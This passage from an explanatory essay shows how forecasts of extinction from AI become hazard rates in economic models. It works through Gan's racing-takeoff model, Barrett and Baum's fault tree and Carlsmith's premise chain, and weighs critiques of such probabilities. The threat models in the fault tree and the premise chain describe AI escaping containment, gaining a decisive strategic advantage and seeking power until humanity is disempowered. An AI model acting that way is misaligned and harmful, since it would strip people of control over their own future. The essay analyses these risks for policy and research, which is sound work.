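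A growth model needs a hazard rate, so the analyst has to convert the forecast. A probability P over t years implies a constant hazard of

δ = −ln(1 − P)/t

A 10 per cent risk over ten years gives 0.105/10, or 1.05 per cent a year. The table applies Jones's rule for how long to run the AI, with growth of 10 per cent a year. It also includes a 30 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within five years, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers says is not an extreme view in some circles (Gowers, 2026, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*).

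| Forecast of extinction | Yearly hazard | Years of AI, log utility | Years of AI, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over a century | 0.105% | 890 | 26 |
| 50% over a century | 0.69% | 84 | 8 |
| 10% over ten years | 1.05% | 35 | 4 |
| 50% over ten years | 6.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% over five years | 7.1% | 0 | 0 |

Irving's 50 per cent has no date, so it could belong in either the second row or the fourth, and the planner might run the AI for 84 years or never switch it on. The 890 years in the first row mean only that, at such a low hazard, the planner has no reason to stop within any period to which the model sensibly applies. They are not a serious plan, since consumption would by then have grown by a factor of more than 10³⁸.

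Even a small error in the time period can reverse the recommendation. The text of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly gives Hubinger's estimate as a risk within the next decade, but the bullet points above it refer to "this decade". If that means by the end of 2030, a little over four years after the article appeared, the hazard is about 2.4 per cent a year instead of 1.05 per cent. A planner with log utility would then never run the AI, instead of running it for 35 years.

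The conditions attached to a probability matter as much as its dates. Jones's hazard applies only while the AI is running, but a forecaster's estimate usually allows for the possibility that it isn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction in ten years because they see an even chance that powerful AI runs throughout that period, and no danger otherwise. If it does run, the risk is 20 per cent, or 2.2 per cent a year. The planner should use 2.2 per cent as the hazard, and would again never switch the AI on.

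The formula also spreads the risk evenly over time. If all of a century's risk falls in the decade after machines surpass people, a constant hazard understates the risk in that decade tenfold and assigns risk to the other nine decades when there is none.

### A 75 per cent risk in 18 months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a far larger number. The paper models three AI companies racing through a "takeoff", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe.

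The hazard accumulated over that period is −ln(0.25) = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 1.5 years gives a hazard of 0.92 a year. A hazard this high is no longer close to the yearly probability of disaster, which here is 60 per cent.

The average also doesn't show when the danger comes. Gan places three quarters of the accumulated hazard in the last three months. The risk is then 29 per cent over the first 15 months. For anyone who gets through them, it is 65 per cent over the last three, when the hazard is 15 times as high.

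Gan's model defines the event as a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, which destroys what every company was racing for. Human extinction would do that, but so might an AI takeover that left people alive. Jones's model requires the probability of death alone. With log utility and 10 per cent growth, his planner rejects any hazard above about 1.7 per cent a year. Gan's average hazard would fall below that limit only if fewer than 2 per cent of these catastrophes killed everyone and the rest did no harm.

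The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative judgements, not estimates of catastrophe risk, so the paper is not evidence that the risk is 75 per cent. Using the scenario this way is reasonable because Gan is studying how much of the danger comes from competition.

### Building the number from steps

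An analyst can break the path to disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each, instead of estimating one overall probability. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) use a *fault tree*, a diagram engineers developed to show how failures combine to cause an accident. The tree joins events with AND if all of them must happen and with OR if one is enough.

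At the top of their tree is a catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence. It requires six conditions:

- It is possible for AI to reach superintelligence by repeatedly improving itself.
- People build a *seed AI* that is able to start this process.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power to dominate the world completely.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
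- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because they consider many of the inputs too uncertain. Their tree still shows how to calculate the risk from those inputs and how sensitive the result would be to them. If each of the six conditions had an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the risk would be 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be 1.6 per cent.

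The words "given the ones before it" are essential because the steps may not be independent. Suppose safe goals fail half the time and deterrence fails half the time. Both fail 25 per cent of the time if the failures are independent, but 50 per cent of the time if one flaw causes both. Dividing a step into smaller ones can also wrongly lower the total. If a 50 per cent step is split into two equally likely parts, each should be given about 71 per cent. An analyst who gives each part 50 per cent halves the estimated risk without any new evidence.

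Barrett and Baum deliberately leave "major global catastrophe" undefined, except that they assume the existence of a superintelligence able to dominate humanity is not itself one. They acknowledge that others may disagree. A loss of control that killed no one would therefore count towards the 75 per cent in Gan's model and towards AI Impacts' figures if it was permanent and severe, but not, on its own, towards a number from their tree.

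Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI gives a probability for each premise of its argument. The argument concerns advanced AI systems that can make plans and understand the strategic effects of having power. Each probability is for the period up to 2070 and assumes that the earlier premises hold.

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
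| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

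The last premise keeps the forecast of what happens separate from the judgment of how bad it is. Someone who accepts every forecast but thinks humans might well flourish under machines could lower the probability of that premise from 95 to 50 per cent, which would reduce the total to 2.7 per cent. To use the chain in Jones's model, an analyst would replace the premise with the probability that disempowerment kills everyone, an adjustment that can't be made to a single survey answer.

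Carlsmith's total covers only one kind of path to existential catastrophe. It excludes, for example, a dictator who uses obedient AI, so it is a lower limit on existential risk from AI as a whole. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on such estimates. They reissued the essay in October 2026, saying that the estimates had become no more rigorous. In their view, a government that uses a probability to justify restricting people must be able to explain that probability to them. They know of three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic, and think all three fail for existential risk from AI.

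*Induction* relies on past cases. A car insurer can use the accident records of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20 per cent depending on which drivers it chooses. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

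*Deduction* relies on a trustworthy model. In one example, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds because he has worked out how the man is searching for a hidden jewel. The risk from asteroids can be estimated in a similar way because their orbits obey known physical laws. Nobody has a tested theory of how societies and future AI systems will behave, and organising guesses into fault trees or premise chains doesn't produce one.

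That leaves *subjective* estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes questions that will soon have answers, such as how long a software task AI will be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. Forecasters can build a record on such questions, but a good record on software is limited evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

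When events are rare, outcomes are also weak evidence of which forecaster is right. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent dangers a 1 per cent chance of happening, and another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance. If none happens, the second looks better, but there would be a 37 per cent chance of that result even if the first were right.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Institute's expert panel, and both accept that estimates of existential risk may be useful to researchers and companies. Their argument is persuasive against basing a costly policy on a single estimate. It is weaker against using probabilities at all, because a government that declines to act is also judging the risk too small to justify the cost.

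Some economists would say that we have no probability to state, not even an unreliable one. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI poses a deeper problem, because nobody can even list everything that might go wrong.

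Under one proposal, one team writes detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates each scenario's probability and cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. One official exercise specifies a car bomb in Atlanta, including the street corner, the amount of radioactive material and the wind direction. Repeating the process identifies some disasters that no one had previously imagined. This should help with disasters whose damage an underwriter can price, but much less with extinction.

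### Doubt about the number and doubt about the event

The difficulty that Carpenter and colleagues describe affects paths more than endpoints. A fault tree tends to understate the risk because it leaves out every route its builders failed to imagine, whereas an endpoint such as "no living humans on 1 January 2100" covers those routes.

Critics sometimes confuse doubt about the probability with doubt about the event. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Survival would disprove a prediction that everyone will be dead in ten years, but it would not disprove a claim that the chance was 10 per cent, because survival is compatible with almost any probability. In the same article, Nate Soares, who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome, says he means "literally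 everyone on the planet dying". Khlaaf and Soares disagree about the evidence, but they agree on which event he means.

If two forecasters could read the same complete history of the next century and still disagree about whether the catastrophe happened, part of their disagreement today is about the definition. They would agree about extinction once they had settled whether successors count, but they might never agree on "similarly severe disempowerment". More data or a better forecasting method would reduce uncertainty about what will happen but wouldn't settle what the definition covers.

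The size of a policy's effect can also be ambiguous. Gowers, who uses "x-risk" to mean extinction by AI, says that reducing its probability by 0.1 per cent would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That is right if the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10 to 9.9 per cent. If the policy removed 0.1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk, lowering it to 9.99 per cent, it would save about 830,000 lives in expectation.

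### Deciding without a precise probability

An analyst can report a range, provided it is wide enough to cover both the disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for about half the variation in its experts' forecasts, across all questions. A range from the lowest to the highest best guess therefore leaves out much of the uncertainty.

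Choosing a policy from a range of probabilities requires a decision rule. One cautious rule is to plan for the highest probability in the range. If the yearly hazard is between 0.1 and 2 per cent, Jones's planner with log utility would then never run the AI, because that is the best choice at 2 per cent. The lower end does not affect the decision, so the debate becomes about where to set the upper end.

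Calculating the probability at which the decision changes is often more useful. Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and would remove 1 per cent of the risk that everyone dies in the next ten years. If we count only American lives, at $10 million each, the programme is worth the money when that risk is above 0.03 per cent. At a constant hazard, the superforecasters' estimate for 2100 implies a risk of about 0.05 per cent over ten years, and the AI experts' implies about 0.4 per cent. Hubinger's is over 10 per cent. All three are above the threshold, so the programme is worth funding under any of them, even though they differ by a factor of about 200.

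If the programme cost $1.5 trillion, the break-even risk would be 4.4 per cent, and only Hubinger's estimate would be high enough to justify the spending. For Jones's planner with log utility, the break-even risk is 15 per cent over ten years of running the AI, and informed people disagree about whether the actual risk is above or below that.

This is close to the advice in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to favour policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One weakness of the method is that the programme's effectiveness is also a guess. At the AI experts' estimate, the $10 billion would be well spent if it removed at least about 0.08 per cent of the risk.

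Robustness checks show which parts of a conclusion depend on the assumed probability. Gan repeats the main calculation with a risk of 25 per cent instead of 75. Racing adds danger because companies compete for the prize and because each ignores the harm it imposes on its rivals. If the analyst removes competition for the prize first, it explains over 90 per cent of the extra danger at the higher risk and 69 per cent at the lower. Averaged over both orders of removal, its share falls from 65 to 44 per cent, so it no longer explains most of the extra danger. Below a risk of about 11.8 per cent, the model cannot reproduce the racing speed it assumes.

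Gan's check varies the probability by a factor of three but keeps the event the same. Estimating the chance of extinction would also require varying the share of these catastrophes that kill everyone. If that share could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, the chance of extinction during the takeoff would range from 2.5 to 67.5 per cent, a factor of 27.
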